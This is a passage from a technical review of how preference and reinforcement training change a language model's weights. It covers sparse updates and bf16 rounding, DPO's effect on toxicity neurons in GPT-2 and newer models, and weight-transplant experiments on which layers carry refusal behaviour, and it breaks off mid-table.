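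DPO tends to use even smaller steps. Mukherjee and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B with a peak learning rate of 0.0000005, at which a weight of 0.02 needs about 120 full steps in the same direction. Suppose that a run has 2,000 steps and the rate stays at its peak. If every step points the same way, the weight moves by 0.001, or about eight gaps. If the steps point up and down at random, the typical distance grows only with the square root of their number:

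$$\sqrt{2000}\times 0.0000005 \approx 0.00002$$

That is about a third of the distance the weight must move, so its stored value would usually stay the same. Over a long run, a weight changes if its gradients keep the same sign, but often doesn't if their signs differ.

The per-step figures suggest that gradients often change sign from one batch to the next. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, the median weight was about 0.018, where the gap between representable values is again 0.00012. If such a weight moved by 0.000003 in the same direction at every step, it would reach a new value about once every 40 steps, so 2.5% of weights like it would change at any given step. Fewer than 0.6% of all the model's weights actually changed per step. The steps must usually have been much smaller than the learning rate or have kept reversing, and both happen when a gradient keeps changing sign.

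*The Path Not Taken* also argues that limited precision alone can't explain why most weights look unchanged. The training software behind many of these models keeps the optimiser's running averages and gradient sums in 32 bits, so small updates in a consistent direction would eventually add up to a visible change. The paper concludes that some property of the pretrained model must also determine which weights receive consistent updates.

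### The three-gate account

The paper calls its explanation the Three-Gate Theory. The first gate is a limit on how far one step of reinforcement learning can change the model's outputs. Some methods impose the limit with a KL penalty, and PPO's clipping has a similar effect without one. For a small weight change $\Delta$, the KL divergence between the old and new models is approximately

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} F\,\Delta$$

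where $F$, the matrix version of the Fisher information, measures how strongly the outputs respond to a change in each direction. If the divergence can't exceed $K$ and the response is at least $\mu$ in every direction the update uses, the length of the update can't exceed $\sqrt{2K/\mu}$.

The second gate is the geometry of the pretrained model. Suppose $K$ is 0.005 and a model has one steep direction, with $F = 100$, and one flat direction, with $F = 1$. A step can go up to 0.01 in the steep direction or 0.1 in the flat one. The paper argues that updates therefore tend to follow flat directions and leave the strongest directions of each weight matrix unchanged. The third gate is rounding, which hides changes that remain small.

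The mathematics of the first two gates limits how large a step can be. It does not prove that the gradient points in a flat direction, so the theory depends on its experiments. Measuring steepness directly would take too much computing, so the paper uses a stand-in called principal weights. These are the largest entries in a simplified version of each matrix that keeps only its strongest directions.

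The first experiment compared weight matrices before and after training. Reinforcement learning barely rotated their strongest directions, while SFT rotated them much more. This held even for two versions of a 14-billion-weight model with similar mathematics scores. Part of the difference may come from the size of the updates, because a small update can't rotate a strong direction very far, and SFT updates tend to be much larger, as in OLMo 2 1B.

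In the second experiment, changes fell on principal weights less often than they would by chance. Rounding could also produce this result. Principal weights tend to be large, and the gaps between representable values are wider for large numbers, so small updates to these weights are more likely to be rounded away.

To test for cause and effect, *The Path Not Taken* altered the geometry of two layers in a 4-billion-weight model without altering what the model computes. Attention passes each vector through a value matrix $W_V$ and later through an output matrix $W_O$. For any rotation $R$,

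$$(W_O R^{\top})(R\,W_V) = W_O W_V$$

so the two matrices can contain entirely different numbers and still have the same effect together. In one of the two layers, the experiment also reordered the attention heads, which are the parallel parts of an attention block. After training, the changed weights in the two altered layers matched those of the original run no better than chance. The untouched layers still matched well.

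This is good evidence that the location of the changes depends on the pretrained model's weight values. But a rotation also changes which entries of a matrix are small, and reordering the heads moves all their weights, so the match would collapse in both cases if the changes simply followed small weights. The experiment therefore can't show whether steepness or weight size determines where the changes occur.

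Hu and colleagues found that by the tenth update in their 30-billion-weight model, 72% to 77% of the weights changing in a matrix had already changed at an earlier update. With well under 1% of weights changing each time, chance would produce an overlap of no more than about 7%. The cause is similarly ambiguous here. The overlap could come from a persistent set of favoured weights, from small weights that change often, or from weights near a rounding boundary that cross it repeatedly.

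The freezing experiments in *The Path Not Taken* are somewhat stronger evidence because they test what the model can learn. They trained only selected weights of a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model and froze the rest. Training only the principal weights, which made up half of the total, gave the worst results. Training the non-principal weights together with the small ones, about 70% of the total, closely reproduced full training. However, bf16 rounding hides updates to large weights for longest, so it may have held back the principal group here too.

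The paper also examined two released versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained with DPO and the other with SimPO, a related method that needs no reference model. In both, as in the mathematics models, the strong directions stayed stable and the changes avoided principal weights. The preference data taught the models to follow instructions, so the result extends the account to DPO but doesn't yet show that it holds for refusals.

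### Data close to the model's own outputs

Mukherjee and colleagues looked for the cause in the training recipe, starting with the KL penalty. GRPO left 69.8% of weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. Four models trained with SimPO, which has no such penalty, kept 76% to 91% of their weights unchanged by the same measure. Limiting the overall size of the gradient also made little difference. These results are evidence against the explicit penalty as a cause, but not against the first gate, because GRPO's clipping still limited how far each update could change the model's outputs.

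Longer training changed more weights, but the unchanged share in their mathematics run eventually levelled off.

They think the most important factor is whether the training text resembles what the model already writes. They reason that a model needs little change to learn from a response it was already likely to produce. The table gives their main comparisons.

| Training | Model | Similar to the model's own outputs? | Weights unchanged |
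|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on its own selected answers | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Yes | 91.2% |
| Repeated rounds of the same (RAFT++) | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Yes | 69.4% |
| SFT on outside examples | Llama 3.1 8B | No | 6.8% |
| DPO after SFT | Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu 3) | Yes | 81.4% |
| DPO | Llama 3.1 8B | No | 6.8% |
| DPO | Zephyr 7B | No | 7.7% |

The first row shows that SFT can leave nine tenths of a model's weights unchanged, so the loss function alone can't explain why SFT usually changes so many.

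The reasoning about small changes needs an extra step, because Adam largely ignores the size of a gradient. If every gradient were a tenth as large, $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ would both shrink tenfold and the weight would move just as far. The direction of the gradients offers a better explanation. When a model trains on responses sampled from itself, its average gradient is exactly zero:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x) = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y|x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

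The last step holds because the probabilities always sum to one. Take a model that begins its reply with "Sorry" 88% of the time and "Sure" 12% of the time. An example that starts with "Sorry" pushes the score of "Sorry" up by 0.12, and an example that starts with "Sure" pushes it down by 0.88. If the examples come from the model itself, the two pushes arrive in proportions that balance:

$$0.88\times 0.12 - 0.12\times 0.88 = 0$$

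If people write the examples and always begin them with "Sorry", every example pushes the probability of "Sorry" up. The steps then go in the same direction and can add up to more than the rounding threshold. Selecting only the model's correct answers leaves some net push, but a weak one if the selected answers resemble the rest. On this reading, the training data and rounding are parts of one explanation, because the data affect how consistent the steps are, and rounding makes weights with inconsistent steps look unchanged.

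Developers usually use a lower learning rate for reinforcement learning than for SFT, as Meta did with Llama 2-Chat, so comparing released models can't separate the effect of the data from that of the step size. Even the result in the first row doesn't separate them, because Mukherjee and colleagues do not report that run's learning rate. A better-controlled test would apply SFT to the same model at the same learning rate for the same number of steps, once on the model's own answers and once on answers written by people.

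### The Zephyr figure

The two DPO models with about 7% of their weights unchanged should be the strongest evidence for the data explanation, since they suggest that DPO changes most weights when the data are unfamiliar. Mukherjee and colleagues describe the test as DPO without earlier SFT, but Zephyr's own report says that its developers ran SFT before DPO.

The paper does not name the checkpoint it subtracted from the finished Zephyr, and the meaning of the figure depends on which one it was. If it was the pretrained base model, Mistral 7B, the difference includes the SFT stage, which could change almost every weight by itself. If it was Zephyr after SFT, then DPO did change most of the weights, but the model had already been through SFT, which the test was supposed to omit. Either way, the figure does not show what DPO does without SFT.

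The numbers are also uncertain, since the figure for Zephyr is 6.8% in the text but 7.7% in the table. The other dense DPO model and the SFT entry for Llama 3.1 are both listed at 6.8%, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. A bit-by-bit comparison of Zephyr before and after its DPO stage would establish the correct figure for that model.

One of their own results is evidence against the data explanation. Mistral-ORPO-β was trained from the pretrained Mistral 7B without an SFT stage, on preference data it had not written, yet 76.9% of its weights stayed the same. This doesn't refute the explanation, because ORPO uses a different loss from DPO and the learning rate may have been low. But it shows that skipping SFT and training on unfamiliar data are not enough to make an update dense.

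### Cancellation inside the DPO loss

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, look for the cause in DPO's own mathematics. They begin by assuming that the weights move so little that each pair's margin changes in a straight line:

$$M_i \approx \Phi_i\cdot\Delta\theta, \qquad \Phi_i = \beta\,(g_c - g_r)$$

Here $g_c$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, as in the discussion of likelihood displacement. $\Phi_i$ lists how much each weight affects the margin of pair $i$. DPO then becomes logistic regression, a standard method for separating two classes, and the total weight update is

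$$\Delta\theta = \sum_i A_i\,\Phi_i$$

where $A_i$ adds up the gradient weight $\sigma(-M_i)$ that the pair receives during training. Pairs the model learns easily soon stop contributing. If training continues forever, the direction of the update comes to depend only on the hardest pairs, which Sasaki and Sato call support pairs.

The theorem describes two kinds of sparsity. Only a few pairs, the support pairs, determine the final direction, and each involves few weights. If there are $k$ support pairs and each pair's $\Phi_i$ has at most $s$ non-zero entries, the final direction involves at most $k \times s$ weights.

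The theorem also assumes that some change to the weights would rank every training pair correctly, and that each $\Phi_i$ is sparse. The first assumption is plausible for a model with far more weights than pairs. Sasaki and Sato support the second by reasoning that two responses to the same prompt often share words, especially near the start, and that the gradients for shared words cancel when DPO subtracts one response from the other. They do not derive sparsity from the structure of the model.

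They tested both kinds of sparsity on GPT-2 and on newer models. With 100 preference pairs, the theoretical maximum number of support pairs was 14 for GPT-2 small and 11 for GPT-2 medium. In five models ranging from 124 million to 9 billion weights, 91% to 95% of the entries in a typical $\Phi_i$ were near zero, compared with 4% to 20% in the corresponding SFT gradient.

Together, the two results only weakly limit how many weights can change. For the small GPT-2, about 8.7% of the entries were not near zero, so 14 pairs with that many entries each could cover the whole model (14 × 8.7% = 122%). The same calculation gives 57% for the medium version. Both estimates are rough because the figures come from different datasets. Still, the final update is sparse only if different pairs involve many of the same weights, which the theorem does not guarantee.

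The concentration on hard pairs also takes more than one epoch (one pass through the data) to develop. If every pair mattered equally, the top 10% would hold 10% of the total weight $\sum A_i$. After one epoch, they held 11% to 12% in GPT-2 and in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The larger models reached 44% and 52% after three epochs, and GPT-2 reached 40% to 44% after a thousand. But the DPO runs in which Mukherjee and colleagues found sparse updates typically lasted one epoch, when this concentration would barely have begun.

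A more basic problem is that Sasaki and Sato analyse plain gradient descent, where a tiny gradient changes a weight by a tiny amount. Adam instead rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, so a weight with a small but consistent gradient moves about as far as one with a large gradient. A near-zero gradient leads to a near-zero step only if it is small enough to be comparable with the constant, usually 0.00000001, that prevents division by zero in Adam's formula. The near-zero entries may therefore be weak evidence of which weights a real DPO run changes.

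The difference between DPO and SFT gradients may still have practical effects. Sasaki and Sato trained GPT-2 on the helpful half of Anthropic's comparisons and measured how much that update changed margins in the harmless half. The effect was 17 to 35 times smaller with DPO than with SFT. When they combined the updates from both halves in one model, the DPO models lost less of what had been learned from each half than the SFT models did. Low interference between helpfulness and harmlessness training would be useful for refusals, though GPT-2 is tiny by current standards.

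### Refusal pairs share few words

The log-probability of a response is a sum with one term per token, and each term depends on all the tokens before it. In refusal training, two responses to the same prompt therefore have identical terms, which cancel exactly, until the first token where they differ. After that, even a word that appears in both responses has a different context, so its gradients need not match.

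If two refusals both began "I cannot help with that request" and diverged later, the gradient terms for the shared opening would cancel. A refusal and a harmful answer usually differ from the first word, so they have no shared opening. For example, Llama 2-Chat's refusal of the scam-email request begins with "I cannot", while an answer might begin with "Subject". Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that cancellation does not occur when the two responses have nothing in common, and that this source of sparsity may then weaken or disappear.

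The pairs that teach refusal best are the ones the theorem covers least. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, training on pairs of similar refusals weakened refusal, while training on contrasting pairs strengthened it, so a careful developer would remove the pairs that cancel most. Some cancellation may remain even in contrasting pairs, because both responses follow the same prompt and the model represents them partly in similar ways. Measuring $\Phi_i$ on a few hundred pairs of refusals and harmful answers would show how much.

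A DPO run on such pairs might leave most weights unchanged anyway. PPO and GRPO often produce sparse updates without training on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Small steps in conflicting directions are enough to explain sparsity in those methods, and they should have the same effect in DPO.

### What "updates most parameters" can still mean

Reinforcement learning changes nearly every weight at nearly every step in the 32-bit copy that many developers keep during training. But the model computes its responses from a copy rounded to bf16. Miahi and Belilovsky call a change compute-visible if it alters the value the model uses the next time it runs. A change that is lost in rounding has no effect on any response, including a refusal.

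Counting only visible changes, SFT usually changes most of a model's weights, while DPO and reinforcement learning usually do not. This suggests that a model that learns to refuse from human-written examples, at an ordinary SFT learning rate, will probably end up with most of its weights changed. A later round of DPO that adjusts when the model refuses will more often change a minority. The method alone does not determine how many weights change, since SFT on a model's own answers can change only a minority, and reinforcement learning can change most of them if the learning rate is high enough.

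When two checkpoints have the same architecture, any difference in their behaviour must come from the weights whose stored values differ. DPO changed about 1.9 billion weights in Tülu 3 8B, but the changed weights that affect refusals could be a much smaller subset.

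## DPO against toxic text: what changes inside the model

Avoiding toxic text differs from refusing a request. When researchers gave GPT-2 the word "Holy" to continue, it wrote a swear word. After DPO against toxic text, it wrote "cow" and went on to praise a book. The prompt contained no request for the model to refuse. The case is still useful here because researchers have studied DPO's internal effects most closely on toxic text, and because it shows how a very small weight update can change what a model writes.

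### Finding the vectors that promote toxic words

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, gave the first detailed account. They used GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 355 million weights in 24 layers. Their method depends on writing the output of an MLP block as a sum:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = g(x\cdot k_i)$$

Here $k_i$ is a detector in $W_{\text{in}}$, and $v_i$ is the matching row of $W_{\text{out}}$, called a value vector. Each pair is a neuron, and $m_i$ is its activation. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons per layer, or 98,304 in total.

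To find the toxic value vectors, Lee and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's final-layer vectors, on about 560,000 online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. The probe's weights define a direction, and the researchers labeled the 128 value vectors closest to that direction "toxic vectors". Multiplying a value vector by the model's token matrix shows which words it promotes. One vector in layer 19 mostly promotes swear words, and one in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

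These vectors affect what the model writes. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, GPT-2's average toxicity score was 0.453 on a scale from 0 to 1. Subtracting the layer-19 vector from the model's final-layer vectors lowered the score to 0.305.

The DPO training data consisted of pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of sentences from Wikipedia. The preferred response was GPT-2's own most likely continuation. The rejected response also came from GPT-2, but with the probe used to push its activations towards toxicity during generation. This gave 24,576 pairs, though training converged after about 6,000. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

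### Small changes that add up

DPO hardly changed the weights. Lee and colleagues report that every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO, but this is weak evidence because most fine-tuned models also score that high. The average difference in norm, which they report as less than 0.00001, is better evidence. Both figures measure the size of the update, not how many weights changed.

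The toxic value vectors were among the weights that barely changed, so the model still contained them, but their activations fell. Lee and colleagues found that the running total (the residual stream) now reached the toxic neurons with a consistent shift, which they call an offset, and set off those neurons' detectors less often.

Suppose a toxic neuron's detector has length 1 and gives $x\cdot k = 3$ on some prompt. GPT-2's non-linear function turns this into an activation of about 3, so the block adds about three times the toxic vector. If the offset lowers $x\cdot k$ by 4, to −1, the activation becomes −0.16 and the toxic vector has almost no effect.

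The offset comes from many small changes in earlier layers. More than 70,000 neurons come before layer 19, and most are inactive on any given prompt. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron has a slightly negative activation instead of exactly zero. If 70,000 neurons each have an activation of −0.1, their value vectors need to move only 0.00057 along the detector's direction to produce the whole offset:

$$70{,}000 \times (-0.1) \times 0.00057 \approx -4$$

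The negative activations also explain a result that surprised the researchers, which was that most value vectors moved in the opposite direction to the offset. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the running total. Plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes a value vector by $-\eta\, m_i G$, and the neuron's contribution to the total therefore changes by

$$m_i \times (-\eta\, m_i G) = -\eta\, m_i^2\, G$$

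The square is never negative, so every neuron shifts the total in the direction that lowers the loss. This holds even for a neuron with a negative activation, because its value vector moves in the opposite direction.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty keeps the changes small and spread out. But GRPO left about as many weights unchanged without that penalty. The choice of data may matter as much, since the preferred responses were ones GPT-2 would already have written.

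Lee and colleagues showed that the toxic vectors can still produce toxic text if they become active again, so the capability remains. This does not establish that quieting those vectors caused most of the improvement, because the offset stays in the running total up to the last layer and could also make toxic words less likely directly.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), including Lee, tested this in GPT-2 medium and three newer models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another. They ran the original model with chosen neurons set to their average activations after DPO, and measured how far toxicity fell. If DPO worked mainly by quieting the toxic neurons, patching those neurons alone should reproduce most of its reduction in toxicity.

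Patching the 256 neurons closest to the toxic direction reproduced only 23.9% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3.1% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. Using a fixed number of neurons may favour GPT-2, because 256 is 0.26% of its neurons but 0.06% of Llama's and Mistral's. This can't explain all the variation between models, because Llama and Mistral have the same number of neurons but very different results.

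The rest of the reduction must come from somewhere else. As in GPT-2, DPO barely changed the value vectors in the newer models, but it slightly shifted activations throughout the MLP blocks. The average shift ranged from 0.66% in Llama to 16.7% in Mistral. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons added less to the toxic direction, and the others added more.

### Four groups of neurons

Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that reduced toxicity into four groups, based on whether the value vector points towards the toxic direction or away from it ("anti-toxic") and whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO. The table gives an invented example of each group. A neuron's toxic contribution is its activation multiplied by the component of its value vector along the toxic direction, which is +0.5 or −0.5 in these examples.

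| Group | Activation before and after DPO | Toxic contribution before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, positive | 0.40 → 0.38 | 0.20 → 0.19 |
| Toxic, negative | −0.10 → −0.12 | −0.05 → −0.06 |
| Anti-toxic, positive | 0.40 → 0.42 | −0.20 → −0.21 |
| Anti-toxic, negative | −0.10 → −0.08 | 0.05 → 0.04 |

Each neuron lowers total toxicity by 0.01. The earlier explanation covered only toxic neurons with positive activations, but an anti-toxic neuron with a negative activation also adds toxicity, and moving its activation closer to zero reduces toxicity just as much. In Llama, the four groups of neurons (toxic or anti-toxic, with positive or negative activations) are almost equal in size. In GPT-2, where 87% of neurons have negative activations on average, the two groups with negative activations make up 90% of the neurons that reduce toxicity.

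The researchers then patched the groups one after another. These percentages, calculated from their scores, show how much of DPO's toxicity reduction each step reproduced.

| Neurons patched | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, positive | 41.2% | 3.1% | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| Plus anti-toxic, negative | 98.2% | 12.2% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| Plus toxic, negative | 104.8% | 41.2% | 74.5% | 85.1% |
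| Plus anti-toxic, positive (all four) | 121.2% | 85.5% | 93.8% | 116.8% |

Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and almost as much in the other two models, though the text matched real Wikipedia sentences slightly less well. But DPO's effect can't be divided into a separate share for each group, because the effect of patching one group evidently depends on which other neurons have changed. In Mistral, patching about 70,000 toxic neurons with positive activations reduced toxicity less than patching the 256 most toxic ones.

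### Why the match with DPO proves less than it seems

The four groups contain only neurons whose changes reduced toxicity, and this selection alone could produce much of the match. For example, if 400,000 neurons each moved a toxicity total by one unit, 53% of them down and 47% up, the total would fall by 24,000. Patching only the neurons that moved it down would lower it by 212,000. With an even split, training would have no net effect, but patching only the neurons that moved the total down would still lower it by 200,000.

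Yang and colleagues accept that patching can reduce toxicity more than DPO does probably because it leaves out the unhelpful neurons. When they patched only those neurons, toxicity rose above its original level in all four models. A better test of the account would be to patch every MLP neuron at once and check whether toxicity falls about as much as it does with DPO.

Most of these neurons also have little to do with toxicity. The correlation between a neuron's activation shift and the toxicity of its value vector never exceeded 0.004, and the researchers describe the shifts as largely random. In GPT-2, they also replaced the single toxic direction with three, for swear words, milder insults and sexual terms. About 74.7% of value vectors pointed towards at least one of these directions and away from another. Three coin flips give a mix of heads and tails 75% of the time, so for a typical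 neuron the label "toxic" or "anti-toxic" may reflect little more than chance.

The slight majority of helpful shifts is probably real, since an imbalance of even 2 points among more than 200,000 neurons would be very unlikely if they shifted independently. However, neurons in the same layer share inputs, so they are not fully independent. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues moved 55% of the neurons by 1% each in whichever direction reduced toxicity, without using anything from the DPO-trained models. The toxicity scores matched DPO's in Llama and were lower than DPO's in the other three models. Small shifts across many neurons can therefore reduce toxicity at least as much as DPO does, which makes a distributed mechanism plausible but doesn't show that DPO uses it.

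The evidence is stronger that a few toxic neurons explain only a small part of DPO's effect, because the researchers chose the 256 neurons by their value vectors, not by whether their changes reduced toxicity.

### Why the estimates differ

The same group had earlier published quite different figures in two workshop papers. *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) attributes 31.8% of the reduction in toxicity to toxic neurons with lowered activations, while *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) gives 4.9%.

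Both figures come from projection, which adds up how much each neuron's contribution to the toxic direction changed. Patching measures how toxic the model's text becomes, including any effects on later layers. The two methods can therefore give different results for the same neurons.

The two workshop figures differ even though both use projection, most likely because they count different neurons as toxic. The larger figure probably includes every neuron that points even slightly towards toxicity and became less active. The smaller one seems to include only neurons that clearly promote toxic words, since that paper treats weakly aligned neurons as a separate source of the reduction.

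In GPT-2, the share of DPO's effect that comes from toxic neurons depends on how they are defined, but it is less than half under each of three definitions. Patching the 59 neurons whose top words include a toxic one reproduces 19.7% of the effect, patching the 256 closest to the probe reproduces 23.9%, and patching the roughly 4,000 in the "toxic, positive" group reproduces 41.2%.

### Preference training as a set of features

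Individual neurons are hard to interpret, and most of those above have no clear meaning. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende et al., 2025) instead used features, which are directions in a model's activations that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as flattery or code syntax. A separate network called a sparse autoencoder finds these directions by learning to rebuild each activation vector from a few of them.

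They kept all the weights of two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, frozen and trained a small adapter at one layer. The adapter reads the running total $x$ and changes it to

$$x' = x + \sum_j s_j d_j$$

where $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $s_j$ is the amount by which the adapter strengthens or weakens it. Most of the $s_j$ are zero. They trained the adapter with SimPO on UltraFeedback, the general preference dataset, and then used a language model to label features as being about alignment (such as ethics, safety and honesty), about style (such as punctuation and list formatting), or about neither.

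To see which features mattered, they switched off the adapter's changes to one category at a time and measured the preference loss.

| Preference loss | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| With the full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Without its changes to alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Without its changes to style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Without either | 5.45 | 4.10 |

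In the smaller model, removing the style changes undid 58% of the improvement and removing the alignment changes undid 1%. In the larger model, the figures were 21% and 6%. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that the adapter learned to treat good presentation as a sign of quality.

The adapter also damaged the models badly. The 9B model's win rate on a general chat test fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. Its score on school mathematics fell from 76% to zero, while a version with all its weights trained by SimPO scored 78%. The adapter may therefore lower the loss in a way that ordinary training does not. The labels are also approximate, as they agreed only moderately with human judgements.

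The study partly supports a distributed account. The adapter changed an average of 95 features per token in the smaller model and 58 in the larger one, drawing on many features that it used less often. In the larger model, more than half of the improvement remained without the style and alignment changes, so many other features must have contributed. But the adapter works at a single layer by design, so the experiment can't show whether ordinary preference training spreads its changes across layers. In the 9B model, the adapter reached a lower preference loss than full training (2.46 against 2.74), so fitting the preferences does not require changes in every layer.

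### What carries over to refusal

Two findings about toxic text probably apply to refusal as well. The first is that small weight changes can add up to a large change in behaviour, because every layer adds to the same running total. The second is that a model can stop producing a kind of text while keeping the weights that produce it, which fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mainly changes how a response begins.

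The role of specific neurons is less likely to carry over to refusals. Toxic text contains toxic words, so a value vector that promotes those words is easy to find. A harmful answer can be polite and use only ordinary words, since the harm depends on what it explains, so there may be no equivalent set of vectors to suppress.

Refusal also requires the model to open with words like "I cannot", which a base model rarely uses in response to a harmful request. The Manacá experiments suggest that it can be hard to make such a rare opening common with DPO. By contrast, "cow" was already among GPT-2's five most likely continuations of "Holy", so DPO only had to move probability from one likely word to another.

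The training data differ in a similar way. The toxicity pairs use ordinary Wikipedia sentences as prompts and train the model to favor harmless text after any prompt. Refusal pairs have to train it to respond differently to harmful and harmless requests. The toxicity experiments therefore have no counterpart to over-refusal, and they can't show how a model distinguishes requests it should decline from those it should answer.

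Yang and colleagues expect to find similar groups of neurons when DPO trains other two-way distinctions, such as biased and unbiased text, but leave this to future work. To test the idea on refusal, researchers would need to repeat the patching on a model trained with refusal pairs, this time including neurons whose changes work against refusal. They would also need to patch the attention blocks, which carry information from the request to the point where the response begins.

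## Weight transplants: which parts carry refusal

The toxicity experiments patched activations, which change with every prompt. Zong and colleagues instead copied weights from a model that refuses harmful requests (the donor) into a sibling model that often complies (the recipient).

### Two donors and two recipients

The first donor is RealSafe-R1-7B, and its recipient is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the 28-layer reasoning model it was fine-tuned from. To create the training data, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025, *RealSafe-R1*) gave harmful prompts to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, and instructed it to refuse when it identified a clear risk. They discarded the answers that didn't refuse and trained the 7B model on the remaining 15,000 for one epoch, or about 117 steps. They used only SFT, with no reward model or preference pairs.

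The second donor is saferlhf_ultra_sft, and its recipient is the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. The donor's training is poorly documented. The "sft" in its name suggests supervised training, while *skyai798/saferlhf_ultra_sft* (2025), a summary page from the hosting company Featherless, says it may have been RLHF. The bigger problem is that the developer started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat version, whereas the recipient is the pretrained base model. A transplant therefore transfers whatever Meta taught the chat version, including how to follow instructions, along with the later safety training.

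The RealSafe pair is thus the cleaner test of safety training, and neither pair isolates RLHF or DPO.

Zong and colleagues took harmful prompts from three benchmarks, TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench. From each, they kept up to 30 prompts that the donor refused and the recipient answered. A score of 27 out of 30 therefore means that the transplant restored refusal on 90% of these prompts, not that the hybrid refuses 90% of all harmful requests. The researchers checked every response by hand.

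Because the models' outputs are partly random, a prompt can pass the filter if the recipient happened to comply once. The DeepSeek recipient already refused 35.5% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, another benchmark, before any safety training. It might refuse a few of the filtered prompts on a second try, even without new weights. Zong and colleagues don't report rerunning the unmodified recipient on these prompts, so the smaller counts need some caution.

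### MLP weights against attention weights

The table shows how many of 30 harmful prompts each hybrid refused. In the two "half" rows, both the attention and MLP weights of those layers were copied.

| Weights copied | RealSafe: TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench | Llama: TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All MLP | 19 | 17 | 27 | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| All attention | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
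| First half of layers | 8 | 11 | 10 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Second half of layers | 9 | 11 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Copying the MLP weights transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention weights in every comparison. Zong and colleagues tested only the RealSafe pair on a larger set of 100 harmful prompts, and the gap there was wider. The MLP hybrid refused 61 of the prompts and the attention hybrid refused 8.

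But the MLPs are also much bigger. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has about 176 million MLP weights and 42 million attention weights, a ratio of about four to one. In the Qwen design that RealSafe uses, the ratio is about seven to one. Copying the MLPs replaces most of the model, so it would probably transfer more refusals than copying the attention weights even if refusal were spread evenly over all the weights.

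The study doesn't control for size, but its other results allow a rough comparison. Zong and colleagues also copied the MLP weights in blocks of four layers. In the Qwen design, each block has about 0.81 billion weights, almost exactly as many as all the attention matrices combined.

| Copied into the RealSafe recipient | Weights | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attention | 0.82 billion | 5 | 2 | 10 |
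| Average MLP block | 0.81 billion | 3.6 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| Best MLP block (layers 8–11) | 0.81 billion | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| All MLP | 5.70 billion | 19 | 17 | 27 |

At equal size, attention does about as well as a typical MLP block, and only the best block does slightly better overall. Results on the larger set are similar, with 8 refusals for attention and between 4 and 13 for single blocks. The MLPs account for most of the refusal that transfers in this pair, but probably because they hold most of the weights, since there is little sign that an MLP weight matters more than an attention weight.

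This comparison is also flawed because the attention weights came from all 28 layers, while the weights in each MLP block came from only four. Copying a random seventh of the MLP weights in every layer would be fairer.

### What the MLP transplant leaves out

The MLP hybrid is also the donor with its attention weights, and some small sets such as the normalisation weights, restored to the recipient's values. The larger set includes only prompts that the donor refused. The hybrid refused 61 of these 100, so as many as 39 refusals depended on weights outside the MLPs. The true number may be lower, because the donor might not refuse all 100 prompts a second time.

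Together, the MLP and attention hybrids refused at most 69 of the 100 prompts, and fewer if they refused some of the same ones. Refusing the other 31 or more seems to require both kinds of weight, or weights that neither transplant copied. In the Llama pair, transplanting the MLPs restored only 4 of 30 refusals on SGXSTest.

A transplant can show that copying one part of a model's weights is enough to transfer some refusals. It doesn't show that training changed only that part, or that the donor model doesn't need its other weights to refuse.

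### Layers 8 to 11

To find out which depths matter, Zong and colleagues ran a greedy search over the four-layer MLP blocks. They first copied the block that produced the most refusals, then repeatedly added whichever remaining block increased refusals most, until they had copied them all. If two blocks tied, they chose the one that gave more safe answers that weren't refusals.

They ran the search once for each pair and benchmark, and all six searches chose layers 8 to 11 first. This sounds decisive, but the margins were tiny:

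| Search | Refusals with layers 8–11 | Best other block |
|---|---|---|
| RealSafe, TwinPrompt | 7 | 6 |
| RealSafe, SGXSTest | 3 | 3 (four blocks) |
| RealSafe, AdvBench | 10 | 9 |
| Llama, TwinPrompt | 2 | 1 |
| Llama, SGXSTest | 0 | 0 (all blocks) |
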